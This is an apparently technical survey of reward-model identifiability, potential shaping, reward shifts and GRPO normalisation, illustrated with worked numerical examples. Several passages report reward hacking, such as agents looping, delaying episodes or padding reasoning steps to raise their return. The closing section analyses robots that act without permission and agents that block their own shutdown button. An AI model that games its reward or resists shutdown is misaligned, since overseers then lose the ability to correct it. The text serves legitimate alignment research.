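Both curves, in their usual form, treat every response as equally noisy. Suppose half of people love a blunt answer and half hate it, while everyone finds a bland answer acceptable. A vote between the two may split evenly, and Bradley–Terry can only represent an even split by giving both answers the same reward.

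Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, study models that give each response a mean reward r and a standard deviation s. With Φ for the cumulative normal curve,

P(A over B) = Φ((r(A) − r(B)) / √(s(A)² + s(B)²)).

Comparisons alone provably can't determine both the mean and the standard deviation of each reward. Adding a constant to every mean, or multiplying all the means and standard deviations by the same positive number, leaves the comparison probabilities unchanged. If responses are compared only within prompts, each prompt can have its own constant and multiplier. Learning the variance therefore leaves the model without a common unit across prompts, as well as without a common zero.

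Suppes and Zinnes had found another way in 1963 to change the scale without changing any preference probability. Three items with means 1, 2 and 5 and variances 1, 2 and 3 can instead have means 1, 2 and 6, with suitable new variances. The scale is weaker than an interval scale because the ratio of the two gaps changes from 1:3 to 1:4. Three items give only three probabilities for six unknowns (three means and three variances), so comparisons among more items would narrow the range of possible values.

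Fang and colleagues add two *anchors*, labels that record whether a response clears a low threshold τ₁ and a high threshold τ₂. Let q₁ and q₂ be the probabilities of clearing them, and let z₁ and z₂ be the points where the cumulative normal curve reaches those probabilities. Then

s = (τ₂ − τ₁) / (z₁ − z₂) and r = τ₁ + s z₁.

With thresholds at 0 and 1, a response that clears the low threshold 84% of the time and the high one 50% of the time has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1. If it clears the low threshold only 69% of the time, the mean is still 1 but the standard deviation is 2. The two rates give two equations for each response's two unknowns, its mean and standard deviation, and the thresholds set the zero and the unit of the scale.

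In simulations by Fang and colleagues, the model with two anchors recovered both quantities, while models trained on preferences alone did not. It also did better than the alternatives on four real datasets with divided votes. But preference datasets rarely include threshold labels, so they generated them from the scores of other reward models or of language models acting as judges. They subtracted one overall mean from these scores and set the thresholds at fixed quantiles. If the outside reward model learned from comparisons within prompts, its arbitrary constants pass into the anchors, so the answer is still mathematically unique but may contain that model's f(x).

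### Differences that people miss

People may also split evenly because they can't see a difference that matters. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, separates comparisons that are hard because the responses are close in value from those that are hard because the difference is hidden, as with a fluent answer that contains a subtle error. In Xing's model,

log odds = d + aΔ,

where Δ is the difference in value that a person would see after careful thought, a is the attention the comparison gets, and d is a default such as a liking for familiar formats. Bradley–Terry assumes that d is 0 and that a is the same for every pair.

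When annotators notice some differences more easily than others, the fitted ranking can be wrong even if the majority prefers the better response in every pair. Suppose the responses gold, silver and bronze have true values 2, 1 and 0. Gold beats silver in 60% of votes and bronze in 60%, but silver beats bronze in 88% because bronze's faults are obvious next to silver. With equal numbers of votes on each pair, the best Bradley–Terry fit scores gold at about 0.98, silver at 1.11 and bronze at 0. Silver ranks first because its large margin over bronze outweighs its narrow loss to gold.

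These votes break the rule that odds multiply, so a developer could detect the problem. Xing ran such a test on 15,001 votes between 32 language models from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers. About 4.2% of the variation in the log odds was cyclic, meaning that no set of scores could reproduce it. Sampling noise alone would produce 2.5% on average and would reach 4.2% less than 1% of the time. The misfit is small and, as Xing acknowledges, pooling votes from different people and prompts could also cause it, and counting ties as half a win for each side weakens the result (p = 0.06).

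Preference data can pass the test even when the learned reward is wrong. If everyone adds a fixed bonus for a familiar format, the odds still multiply and Bradley–Terry fits perfectly, but the learned reward is value plus bonus. Xing proves that if the defaults can vary freely from pair to pair, any reward fits the votes. Even with no defaults, uneven attention can make any reward that agrees with the majority on each pair fit the votes. The votes then don't determine the sizes of the reward gaps, which the noise was supposed to reveal.

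Xing proposes recording response times as well as choices, based on an analysis of an earlier experiment in which 25 people made 31,854 judgements about which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle. A single choice carried almost no information about how much closer one bar was (0.0001 bits), while the response time carried 0.035 bits. People took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally close and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest. This supports using response times to measure visible differences. The experiment varied the size of the difference but did not hide it, so it doesn't show whether response times can reveal an error that an annotator never noticed.

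### Annotators of unknown reliability

Differences between annotators can put even the order in doubt. Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026), in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, give each annotator k a trust value α_k and model their choices as

P(A over B) = σ(α_k (R(A) − R(B))).

The trust value α_k is positive for a reliable annotator, zero for one who guesses, and negative for one who consistently prefers the worse option. Reversing the sign of the reward and of every trust value leaves all the probabilities unchanged. The votes alone therefore don't determine whether one annotator in an otherwise reliable group consistently prefers the worse option or that annotator is the only reliable one.

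Their Theorem 1 shows that the votes determine the reward up to R' = aR + b, where a is any nonzero number, under two conditions. The comparisons must link all the trajectories, and the informative annotators must overlap in the pairs they judge, either directly or through a chain of other annotators. The result is an interval scale except that a can also be negative, which reverses the ranking. Setting the largest absolute trust value to 1 fixes the reward's unit but not its sign.

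Hosseini and colleagues determine the sign by assuming that reliable annotators outnumber adversarial ones. They start training with all rewards at zero and all trust values equal, so the first update follows the majority. In 200 simulated runs with three reliable annotators and one adversary, the method found the right sign every time. When they started from large random rewards, it found the right sign in only 36% of runs. With one reliable annotator and three adversaries, starting from zero gave the wrong sign in every run.

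More votes of the same kind therefore cannot replace the assumption about the majority. The assumption is reasonable if the adversaries are a few careless or malicious workers, but it is riskier when a persuasive but false answer fools most annotators, because the method would then treat the few who noticed the error as adversaries and reverse their votes.

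## Potential shaping

Even when annotators are perfectly reliable, their comparisons of complete trajectories don't fully determine the reward. Moving reward from one step to another leaves the comparisons unchanged, as long as the changes cancel over the whole trajectory. Reinforcement learning researchers call this potential shaping, and they began using it to solve a practical problem.

An agent that gets no reward until it reaches a goal may wander for a long time before finding it, so designers add small rewards along the way, but these can encourage the wrong behaviour. *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a lecture by Klassen (2016), quotes Randløv and Alstrøm, who in 1998 trained a program to ride a bicycle. They rewarded it for riding towards the goal and didn't punish it for riding away, and it rode in circles.

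Klassen gives a small example. On a short track, each move has a reward of −1 and reaching the goal has a reward of 100. Suppose we add a bonus of 3 for each move towards the goal. A move forward then gives 2 and a move back gives −1, so going forward and back gives a total of 1, and without discounting the agent can accumulate reward forever by repeating this. Subtracting 3 for each move back fixes the problem, because going forward and back then gives −2, as it did before the bonus.

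Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, traced such bugs to bonuses that lack this balance. Their general recipe gives every state s a number Φ(s), its *potential*, and adds

F(s, s') = γΦ(s') − Φ(s)

to the reward for moving from s to s'. On Klassen's track γ is 1, and the potential rises by 3 with each position.

### The theorem in both directions

The first half of the theorem is that adding F leaves the set of best policies unchanged in every environment. The second half is that adding any other function changes the best policies for some reward in some environment, so a designer who knows nothing about the transition probabilities can safely add only F. The course notes *Reward Shaping* credit an earlier form of the first half to Porteus (1975).

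To prove the first half, add up the discounted shaping terms along one course of behaviour:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The first bracket adds γΦ(s₁) and the second subtracts it. The second adds γ²Φ(s₂) and the third subtracts it, and so on. After T steps only the two ends of this *telescoping sum* remain:

G' = G − Φ(s₀) + γᵀΦ(s_T).

The last term shrinks to zero if γ is below 1, the potential is bounded and the episode never ends. The return then changes by −Φ(s₀), which depends only on where the agent starts. Every policy's expected return changes by the same amount, so shaping preserves the entire policy ranking, including which policies are best, and the regret of every policy. The result holds in every environment because the calculation doesn't use the transition probabilities.

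The condition that the potential is bounded matters only in environments with infinitely many states. In a variant of an example from *Calculus on MDPs* (Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave, 2022), an agent starts at 0 on the number line, picks a direction and keeps going. With γ = 0.9, a potential that is 0 at the start and everywhere to the left, and 1.11, 2.35, 3.72 and so on to the right, adds exactly 1 to every step right and nothing to any step left. This raises the return from going right by 10, because the potential grows fast enough that its discounted value approaches 10 instead of 0.

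Jenner and colleagues also prove the second half of the theorem, and their argument is short enough to sketch. Suppose F is safe to add to every reward in every environment. Then it is safe to add to a reward of zero, under which all policies are equally good, so all policies must also be equally good under F alone. Two actions that lead to the same next state must therefore earn the same F, or one of them would be better. Now take any two endless courses of behaviour that start in s. Some environment lets the agent follow either one, so F must give both the same return. Call this return −Φ(s). Splitting off the first step gives

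−Φ(s) = F(s, s') − γΦ(s'),

which rearranges to F(s, s') = γΦ(s') − Φ(s).

Ng and colleagues assumed for this half that any state might lead to any other. A designer usually knows more than that, for example that a robot moves on a grid and can't jump across it, even if the positions of the walls are uncertain. Jenner and colleagues show that shaping is still the only safe addition under the weaker condition that wherever a state might lead to two different next states, different actions might lead to them.

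A designer who knows the transition probabilities has more options. For example, giving the delivery robot a flat reward of 7 for taking the stairs was safe as long as the chance of a fall stayed at 0.2.

### Two routes to the same end

Suppose an agent in state s₀ can reach the end by two routes, with γ = 0.9. Route one goes through s₁, with a reward of 0 for the first step and 1 for the second. Route two goes straight to the end for a reward of 0.5. Route one has a return of 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 and route two has a return of 0.5, so route one is better. We then shape the reward with Φ(s₀) = 2, Φ(s₁) = 5 and Φ(end) = 0.

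| Step | Original reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| s₀ to s₁ | 0 | 0 + 0.9 × 5 − 2 = 2.5 |
| s₁ to end | 1 | 1 + 0.9 × 0 − 5 = −4 |
| s₀ to end | 0.5 | 0.5 + 0.9 × 0 − 2 = −1.5 |

Route one now returns 2.5 + 0.9 × (−4) = −1.1, and route two returns −1.5. Both returns have fallen by 2, the potential of s₀, so route one's is still higher by 0.4. But the order of the three steps by reward has reversed, and the step from s₁ to the end has gone from the highest reward to the lowest.

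If the reward is used only to rank policies, both columns of numbers work equally well. "Route one has a higher return than route two" is true in both columns. "The step from s₁ to the end earns the most" is true in only one, so it fails the test for meaningfulness and doesn't describe anything the two rewards have in common. A developer who inspects a learned reward by listing the steps with the highest scores may therefore be looking at an artifact of which equivalent reward was learned.

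Shaping can change which of two returns is higher if they start from different states. An agent that begins in s₁ has an original return of 1, slightly more than the 0.9 for route one from s₀. After shaping, the returns become −4 and −1.1, so route one now ranks higher. Policies can still be compared across several starting states if both face the same mix of starts, because the average potential cancels. Shaping preserves comparisons between trajectories that begin in different states, or between policies tested on different starts, only if the potential is the same at every starting state.

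For shaping to leave a comparison between unfinished courses unchanged, the courses must begin in the same state. They must also stop in the same state and have the same length, since otherwise the term γᵀΦ(s_T) can differ between them. People's judgements about short fragments therefore carry information about the potential that their judgements about complete courses don't, which is why the fragment comparisons in Theorem 3.8 ruled out shaping.

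### Values and advantages

Reinforcement learning algorithms use several quantities derived from the return. The *value* V(s) is a policy's expected return from state s. The *Q-value* Q(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and then following the policy. The *advantage* A(s, a) is Q(s, a) − V(s), or how much better the action is than the policy's usual behaviour. Skalse and colleagues list how shaping affects each of these quantities in their Lemma B.1.

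| Quantity | After shaping |
|---|---|
| Return of a fragment of n steps | G + γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀) |
| Return of an endless course | G − Φ(s₀) |
| Q-value | Q(s, a) − Φ(s) |
| Value | V(s) − Φ(s) |
| Expected return of a policy | J(π) − the average of Φ over starting states |
| Advantage | A(s, a), unchanged |

A policy that tosses a fair coin between the two routes has a value of 0.7 at s₀, with Q-values of 0.9 and 0.5 and advantages of 0.2 and −0.2. Shaping changes the value to −1.3 and the Q-values to −1.1 and −1.5, but leaves the advantages unchanged. The choice of potential therefore affects how good a state is, but not how much better one action is than another in that state.

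An especially useful potential sets Φ(s) to the value of s under the best policy. Klassen points out that this makes the best achievable value zero everywhere. In the example, Φ(s₀) = 0.9 and Φ(s₁) = 1, so the two steps of route one earn 0 each and route two earns −0.4. The agent only has to look one step ahead, because every good move now earns 0 and every mistake is penalized immediately. Nobody knows the best values before training, but a rough guess can help. If a robot on a grid moves as intended about 80% of the time and receives a reward of −1 per move, a goal 8 squares away should take about 10 moves, which suggests a potential of −10.

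### Where and when episodes stop

Most training episodes are finite, so the last term, γᵀΦ(s_T), doesn't shrink to zero by itself. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, gives an example with two terminal states. Reaching the first earns 0 and reaching the second earns 100. Suppose the potentials are 1,000 at the first, 10 at the second and 0 at the state before them. The shaped rewards are then 1,000γ and 100 + 10γ, and the agent wrongly prefers the first state whenever γ is above 10/99, or about 0.1.

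The remedy is to set the potential to zero wherever an episode stops, as Skalse and colleagues require in their definition of shaping. An older proposal, to drop the shaping term from the final step, only moves the problem back by one state. If the potential of s₁ in the two-route example were −5, dropping the final term would give route one a return of −5.6 and leave route two at 0.5.

With discounting, having a single terminal state is not enough to avoid the problem. If the state where both routes end has a potential of 10 instead of 0, route one gains 0.81 × 10 because it takes two steps, and route two gains 0.9 × 10 because it takes one. Their returns become 7.0 and 7.5, so the worse route now has the higher return. On Klassen's undiscounted track, the goal can keep a potential of 9 because every route that reaches it gains the same 9.

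Time limits also count as endings. If a developer stops every episode after 50 steps, the state the agent is in at that point is terminal for that episode, and Grześ shows that its potential must be zero there. The same state can keep its ordinary potential when an agent passes through it in the middle of another episode. If the developer forgets to set the final potential to zero, the damage depends on the discount factor γ. With γ = 0.9 and potentials between 0 and 10, the leftover term after 50 steps is at most about 0.05, which can only reverse the ranking of policies that were nearly tied. With γ = 1, it can be as large as 10, however long the episode.

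Potentials can also change during training, for instance when a program keeps re-estimating them. *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping* (Devlin and Kudenko, 2012) proves that this is harmless, even if the potentials never settle, provided the designer uses each state's potential as it stood when the agent arrived there. The amount added on arrival then equals the amount subtracted on departure, so the sum telescopes as before.

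If the shaping reward uses the latest potential instead, the terms no longer cancel. Say Φ(s₁) is 5 when the agent arrives and a program raises it to 8 before the agent leaves. The shaping reward adds a term based on 5 on arrival and subtracts one based on 8 on departure, so route one returns −3.8, worse than route two's −1.5.

### The same optimum, but different learning

If shaping never changes the best policy, it may seem odd that it helps at all. Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, explains what it does for Q-learning, an algorithm that keeps a table of estimated Q-values. After each step with reward r, the algorithm moves its estimate for the action it took by a fraction of the error

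r + γ max Q(s', a') − Q(s, a),

where the maximum is over the actions available in the next state.

Suppose one learner receives the shaped reward and starts with every estimate at 0, while another receives the original reward and starts with every estimate at Φ(s). When both step from s₀ to s₁ in the two-route example, the first learner's error is 2.5 + 0.9 × 0 − 0 = 2.5, and the second's is 0 + 0.9 × 5 − 2 = 2.5. Wiewiora proves by induction that the errors are also equal at every later step if both learners have the same experiences, so their estimates always differ by exactly Φ(s). Because that difference is the same for every action in a state, a learner that chooses actions by comparing the actions' estimates within a state, as almost all do, behaves identically in both cases.

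So a fixed potential amounts to a set of initial guesses about how good each state is. With unlimited experience the guesses wash out, but until then they decide where the agent looks. Wiewiora notes that if the initial estimates are too low, finding a goal for the first time can take a number of steps that grows exponentially with the size of the environment, while in deterministic environments optimistic estimates keep the growth polynomial. A badly chosen potential can slow learning down just as a good one speeds it up. (The equivalence fails for potentials that change during training, as Devlin and Kudenko show, because a starting table can't anticipate later changes.)

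The shaping theorem guarantees that two rewards that differ only by shaping have the same best policy, but real training runs of the same limited length can still produce different policies from them. When several agents learn together, more training may not remove this difference. Devlin and Kudenko report that shaping leaves the Nash equilibria (the combinations of policies in which no agent gains by changing only its own policy) unchanged, but it can change which equilibrium the agents reach.

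### Shaping in language models

When a language model's whole response counts as one action, the episode ends after that action, and the final state has a potential of zero. Shaping then adds −Φ(x) to the score of every response to prompt x. Preference data don't determine this per-prompt constant. DPO's implicit rewards differ from the original rewards by such a constant, which in the earlier example corresponds to a potential of 0.62 at the prompt.

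Shaping is more useful when a model works through a problem in steps and a checker gives a reward of 1 for a correct final answer. Let the potential be the estimated chance of success given the text so far, with no discounting. Suppose it is 0.4 at the prompt, rises to 0.7 after a good first step and falls to 0.2 after a mistake, but the model still answers correctly. The shaped rewards are 0.3, −0.5 and 0.8, which add up to 0.6, the original 1 minus the 0.4 at the prompt. The model gets feedback on each step, and however poor the estimates are, shaping doesn't change the ranking of policies or the optimal policy in KL-regularised training.

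Small departures from the formula undo this. If the developer rewards rises in the estimate and ignores falls, a model can earn 0.5 each time it makes the mistake and corrects it, just as the bicycle could earn reward by riding in circles. Errors involving length limits are easier to miss. Suppose the limit cuts off a response while the estimate is 0.7, and the developer forgets to set the potential to zero there. That response gets a total of 0.7 − 0.4 = 0.3, while a finished but wrong answer gets −0.4. The checker gives both 0, so the shaped reward now favours promising work that never reaches an answer.

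## Rescaling a reward and shifting its zero

Rescaling a reward multiplies it by the same positive number at every step, and shifting it adds the same number at every step. Both look simpler and safer than shaping, but a shift can change which policy is best. Expected utility theory allows both changes only to the value of a whole outcome, whereas a reward function assigns values to individual steps.

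### What choices between gambles reveal

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern worked out expected utility theory in the 1940s. They considered a person who chooses consistently between *lotteries*, which are gambles with known probabilities. For example, someone who prefers A to B should also prefer a 30% chance of A to a 30% chance of B when the other 70% leads to the same outcome in both lotteries. If the person's choices meet a few conditions like this, there is a *utility function* u such that the person always picks the lottery with the higher expected utility.

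Such choices also let us measure u. Suppose a customer prefers delivery today to delivery tomorrow, and prefers either to losing the parcel. We assign delivery today a utility of 1 and a lost parcel a utility of 0. We then offer the customer either delivery tomorrow for certain or a gamble that brings the parcel today with probability p and otherwise loses it. If the customer is indifferent at p = 0.9, delivery tomorrow has a utility of 0.9. The values 1 and 0 were arbitrary, and with 50 and −50 instead, delivery tomorrow would have a utility of 40. Every utility function that fits the customer's choices has the form au + b, with a > 0, so utility lies on an interval scale. This method measures the gaps between utilities by the odds that a consistent person will accept, whereas Bradley–Terry estimates them from people's mistakes.

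Skalse and colleagues apply this result to whole trajectories, with the return as the utility. Under their Theorem 3.12, preferences between lotteries over trajectories determine the reward up to a positive factor, potential shaping with the same potential at every starting state, and any change to steps the agent can never reach.

The factor is easy to explain, because multiplying every reward by a multiplies every return by a. The shift b takes more work, since it has to go somewhere among the steps. Suppose two rewards give returns that differ by b on every trajectory from a starting state. Take a state s that the agent can reach in n steps. The return of a trajectory through s is

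G(whole) = G(first n steps) + γⁿ G(rest).

The two rewards differ by b over the whole trajectory and by some fixed amount over the first n steps, so they must differ by the same amount over every continuation from s. This gives each state a single number, which is its potential.

The two free choices for returns therefore become many more for rewards: one scaling factor, one potential shared by all the starting states, and a separate potential for each other state except the terminal ones, where the potential is zero. Adding a constant to every step's reward is safe only where it is a case of shaping.

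(Lotteries also reveal more than the policy ranking in one building does. Giving the delivery robot a flat 7 for the stairs left every policy's expected return unchanged, but a lottery can offer certain arrival by the stairs, which the building can't. The original reward puts that above the ramp, by 10 to 9, and the flat reward puts it below.)

### Adding a constant to every step

In a task that never ends, adding c to every step is shaping with the constant potential Φ = −c/(1 − γ), because

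γΦ − Φ = −(1 − γ)Φ = c.

With γ = 0.9 and c = 2, the potential is −20 and every return rises by 20, so the policy ranking stays the same. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Algorithm Configuration* (2025) uses the same constant-potential argument for a program that learns to tune another algorithm's settings.

The argument fails when the task can end, because the potential must be zero at a terminal state. Suppose an agent earns −1 per step and can either leave in one step or stay forever.

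| Reward | Leave at once | Stay for ever |
|---|---|---|
| −1 per step | −1 | −10 |
| 2 added to every step | 1 | 10 |
| 2 added to every step, but 20 to the step that ends the task | 19 | 10 |

Adding 2 per step makes staying the better choice. In the last row, which shows the shaping version, the final step earns an extra 0 − (−20) = 20, so leaving is again ahead by 9, as it was under the original reward. That 20 equals the discounted total of 2 per step forever, so the shift is harmless if the agent keeps receiving it after the task ends.

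Most software stops adding up rewards when an episode ends, which is the same as giving a reward of 0 at every later step. Zero is therefore the value of having finished, and adding a constant c to the reward of every earlier step changes how those steps compare with finishing. The shift adds c(1 − γᵀ)/(1 − γ) to the return of an episode of T steps, so it doesn't change how policies compare if all episodes have the same length. It is therefore harmless for a chatbot whose whole response counts as one step.

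Shifting a reward can change how fast an agent finds the best policy, even where it can't change which policy is best. Wiewiora's equivalence implies that a Q-learning program that starts with its estimates at zero and has 2 subtracted from every reward behaves as if it had the original reward and initial estimates of +20. These high initial estimates make it try more actions. *Optimistic Curiosity Exploration and Conservative Exploitation with Linear Reward Shaping* (2022) found that a negative shift sped up Q-learning considerably in a small goal-reaching task.

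### Survival bias in learned rewards

Shifts cause trouble in practice because some methods for learning a reward fix its sign before training. In adversarial imitation learning, a discriminator network estimates the probability D that a step came from an expert rather than the agent in training. The agent's reward increases with D. One common reward, −log(1 − D), is never negative, and another, log D, is never positive.

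Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) showed this effect in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, using a task with three states. The expert moves from the first state to the second and then to the goal. With the positive reward, a fully trained discriminator gives a reward of 0.301 for the first move, 0.477 for the second and about 0 for going back. With γ = 0.99, the expert's route has a return of 0.773. An agent that goes back once and repeats the first move before finishing gets 1.059, so departing from the expert's route increases its return.

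In a more worrying experiment, they used Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot whose episode ends when it falls. They froze an untrained discriminator at D = 0.5, so every step earned the same positive reward. With no demonstrations and no reward learning, the robot still reached about a third of the expert's score and beat an agent that copied the expert's actions directly. A good result on such a task may therefore reflect the sign of the reward more than anything the network learned. When a robot arm had to finish a task quickly, the same form of reward failed completely, even with 600 human demonstrations.

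Their remedy was to learn a reward for the state after the end of an episode instead of leaving it at zero. This works less well when an episode can end in several ways. Jena, Agrawal and Sycara (2020), in *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions*, tested a room with four doors where opening any door ended the episode but only the red door counted as success. The remedy assigns the same state to every ending, so a large reward for that state can make a wrong door nearly as attractive as the red one. Always-negative rewards also did badly in such rooms, because an agent that loses reward on every step ends the episode as soon as it can.

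Jena and colleagues also worked out when an agent with positive rewards will put off finishing. Suppose it earns R for an expert step and 0 for any other. At the last step it can finish and collect R, or alternate wrong and right steps forever and collect γR + γ³R + …, which equals γR/(1 − γ²). Delaying earns more reward when the discount factor γ is above 0.618, and developers usually set γ close to 1.

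They recommended the reward log D − log(1 − D), which can take either sign but may still be negative on average. Konstantinidis, Sackmann and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Efficient and Robust Behavior Models for Multi-Agent Driving Simulation*, used it to train simulated drivers. Their discriminator usually recognised simulated driving, so the average reward was below zero and drivers tended to end their episodes as fast as possible, by crashing or leaving the road. An earlier version of the method added 5 to the reward at every step. The new version recalculates the shift throughout training to keep the average reward at a chosen target. For one existing model, this reduced the share of vehicles that collided from 1.09% to 0.67% on one dataset and from 1.38% to 0.70% on another.

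Konstantinidis and colleagues describe the added constant as leaving the optimal behaviour unchanged with respect to the discriminator. That doesn't follow when a crash ends the episode, and their own tests are evidence against it. Raising the target made the simulated drivers crash less, but on one dataset, raising it beyond about 9 also made them stray further from where the real drivers had gone. Choosing the shift therefore means deciding how much to weigh avoiding crashes against realism, which the demonstrations don't determine.

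Language models that receive a reward for each reasoning step have a similar problem. *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning* (2024) found that a model could raise its return by repeating unnecessary steps. One of its fixes subtracts a threshold from every step's reward and caps the result at zero, so an extra step can never add to the return.

### Multiplying by a positive factor

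When only the ranking of policies matters, multiplying a reward by a positive factor is safer than shifting it, because every expected return and every regret is multiplied by that same factor, whether or not the task ends. For the delivery robot, always taking the stairs still has twice the regret of tossing a coin, though its regret equals 2 only in the original unit.

In KL-regularised training the factor does matter, because the reward competes with a penalty. For a prompt x, define

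π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z,

where π_ref is the starting policy and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Substituting this into the training objective gives

E[r] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref) = β log Z − β KL(π ‖ π*).

The first term on the right doesn't depend on π, and the KL divergence in the second is zero only when π equals π*, so π* is the optimum. Suppose the starting probabilities of three responses are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and their rewards are 0, 1 and 2.

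| Rewards | β | Optimal probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2 | 1 | 0.18, 0.29, 0.53 |
| 5, 6, 7 | 1 | 0.18, 0.29, 0.53 |
| 0, 2, 4 | 1 | 0.04, 0.16, 0.80 |
| 0, 2, 4 | 2 | 0.18, 0.29, 0.53 |

The shift cancels in Z, but doubling the rewards changes the policy unless β doubles too. The coefficient β is therefore in units of reward, and we can't say whether a β of 0.1 is small without knowing the unit. If the unit is the log odds of people's votes and β is 0.1, a response that wins 73% of votes against another has its probability relative to that other response multiplied by e¹⁰, or about 22,000. Skalse and colleagues prove a similar result for environments with many steps. If a policy chooses better actions with exponentially higher probability, at a fixed temperature, shaping the reward leaves the policy unchanged but rescaling the reward can change it.

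### What GRPO's normalisation removes

Many developers now avoid choosing a unit by letting the training algorithm do it. Group Relative Policy Optimisation (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train its R1 reasoning model, samples a group of responses to each prompt and replaces each reward with

A_i = (r_i − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group).

Suppose four responses score 1, 2, 3 and 6. The mean is 3 and the standard deviation 1.87, so the advantages are −1.07, −0.53, 0 and 1.60. Multiplying all four scores by a positive number or adding a constant to them leaves the advantages unchanged, even if the factor and shift differ from prompt to prompt. Four responses to another prompt, scoring 2.98, 2.99, 3.00 and 3.03, therefore get the same advantages. If the reward model's errors are larger than 0.01, its noise on the second prompt counts as much as real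 differences on the first.

Vojnovic and Yun (2025), in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?*, analysed the policies that GRPO training converges to. GRPO normalises the rewards but not the penalty for leaving the starting policy, so doubling every reward does not change the balance between them. In large groups, the reward term becomes the expected reward divided by the standard deviation of the current policy's rewards for that prompt. This makes β, the penalty's weight, easier to interpret, because a value of 0.04, the default they report for one widely used training library, is relative to the spread of the rewards.

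Normalising by the spread helps when the reward has an arbitrary multiplier for each prompt, as in the models with a separate noise level for each response, but it removes information when the unit of reward is comparable across prompts. *Plan-R1* (2025), which trains a planner for vehicles, points out that GRPO implicitly weights each group by the inverse of its standard deviation, which can distort training when reward sizes reflect priorities.

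Some bonuses have no effect because normalisation cancels them. If a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, adding a bonus of 0.5 for correct answers multiplies every reward by 1.5, and normalisation removes that factor. *Self-Evolving Spatial Reasoning in Vision Language Models via Geometric Logic Consistency* (2026) proves this for its own bonus for consistent answers, and notes that the cancellation isn't guaranteed when the base reward has more than two levels.

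A 2025 variant called Dr. GRPO subtracts the mean but doesn't divide by the standard deviation. In the example, the best response gets an advantage of 3 on the first prompt and 0.03 on the second, which preserves the hundredfold difference in the gaps. Shifting all of a prompt's rewards by a constant still has no effect, but rescaling them does, so the developer again has to choose β to suit the reward's unit. Vojnovic and Yun show that removing the division restores the reward term of ordinary KL-regularised training. To recover the exponential formula, a developer must also change the penalty, because GRPO's penalty behaves like a KL divergence in the opposite direction.

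*Nautile-370M* (2026), which describes a small reasoning model, gives another reason to drop the division, which inflates the influence of very easy and very hard prompts. GRPO's implicit weight is 3.0 when one response in eight is correct, compared with 2.0 when half are.

When GRPO uses groups of two, dividing by the standard deviation leaves only +1 for the better response and −1 for the worse. *GradAlign* (2026) uses this to show that normalisation can change the direction of training as well as its speed. If three equally likely responses have rewards of 0, 1 and 3, ordinary training initially makes the middle response slightly less likely, because 1 is below the average of 1.33. GRPO with pairs gives the middle response +1 against the lowest and −1 against the highest, so its expected initial update is zero. Changing the 3 to 300 would make no difference under GRPO with pairs, because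 only the order of the rewards matters. With rewards of only 0 and 1, normalisation preserves the expected direction of training for a single prompt.

The practical effect of the division seems to vary. In *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026), which adds a bonus for diverse answers, the division moved the point where training settles by up to 0.19 on a scale from 0 to 1. It made little difference on a dataset of survey opinions.

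### Cut-offs and the value of being switched off

A filter that keeps every response above a cut-off score depends on both the zero and the unit of the reward. Rescaling and shifting the cut-off along with the scores keeps the same responses, unless each prompt's scores are shifted by a different constant. A cut-off on the gap between two responses to the same prompt depends only on the unit. Requiring each response to beat a reference answer to the same prompt depends on neither, because it replaces an arbitrary number with an outcome that people can compare.

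The well-known model in *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) appears to depend on an absolute zero of utility. In it, a robot is unsure how much a person would value some action. The robot can act, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the person decide whether to switch the robot off. A rational person allows the action if its utility is at least 0.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues define 0 as the utility of the robot being off, so a person who allows an action only if its utility is above 0 is comparing the action with switching the robot off. Adding the same constant to both utilities doesn't change that comparison. Suppose the robot thinks the action is equally likely to be worth 4 or −2. The person would allow it at 4 and switch the robot off at −2, and would make the same choices if 10 were added to the utilities of both acting and being off.

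| Utilities | Act at once | Switch off | Ask first |
|---|---|---|---|
| As given, with off at 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 10 added to every outcome | 11 | 10 | 12 |
| 10 added to the action only | 11 | 0 | 11 |

Asking is worth 2 in the first row because the person allows the action when it is worth 4 and switches the robot off when it is worth −2. Adding 10 to every outcome still leaves asking 1 ahead of acting without permission. The last row repeats the imitation learners' mistake of shifting every outcome except the one where the agent stops. The robot then expects the person to allow the action every time, so it gains nothing by asking, and even a small chance that the person errs would make it prefer to act without permission.

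The unit of utility also matters if the person makes mistakes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also study a person who allows the action with probability σ(U/τ), where U is the action's utility and τ sets how noisy the person's choice is. With τ = 10, asking is worth 0.75 in the example and acting at once is worth 1, so the robot does better by acting. If the utilities are multiplied by 10 and τ stays the same, asking is worth 18.4 and acting is worth 10. A designer who rescales the robot's utilities without rescaling τ would therefore reach the opposite conclusion about whether the robot leaves its off switch alone.

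*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) analyses an agent that can press its own shutdown button, leave it unpressed or block it. Under the paper's assumptions, an agent that prefers what it expects with the button unpressed to what it expects with the button pressed will reliably block the button. The result is stated entirely in terms of preferences between lotteries, which are the same for every choice of unit and zero, so it does not depend on where the zero is.

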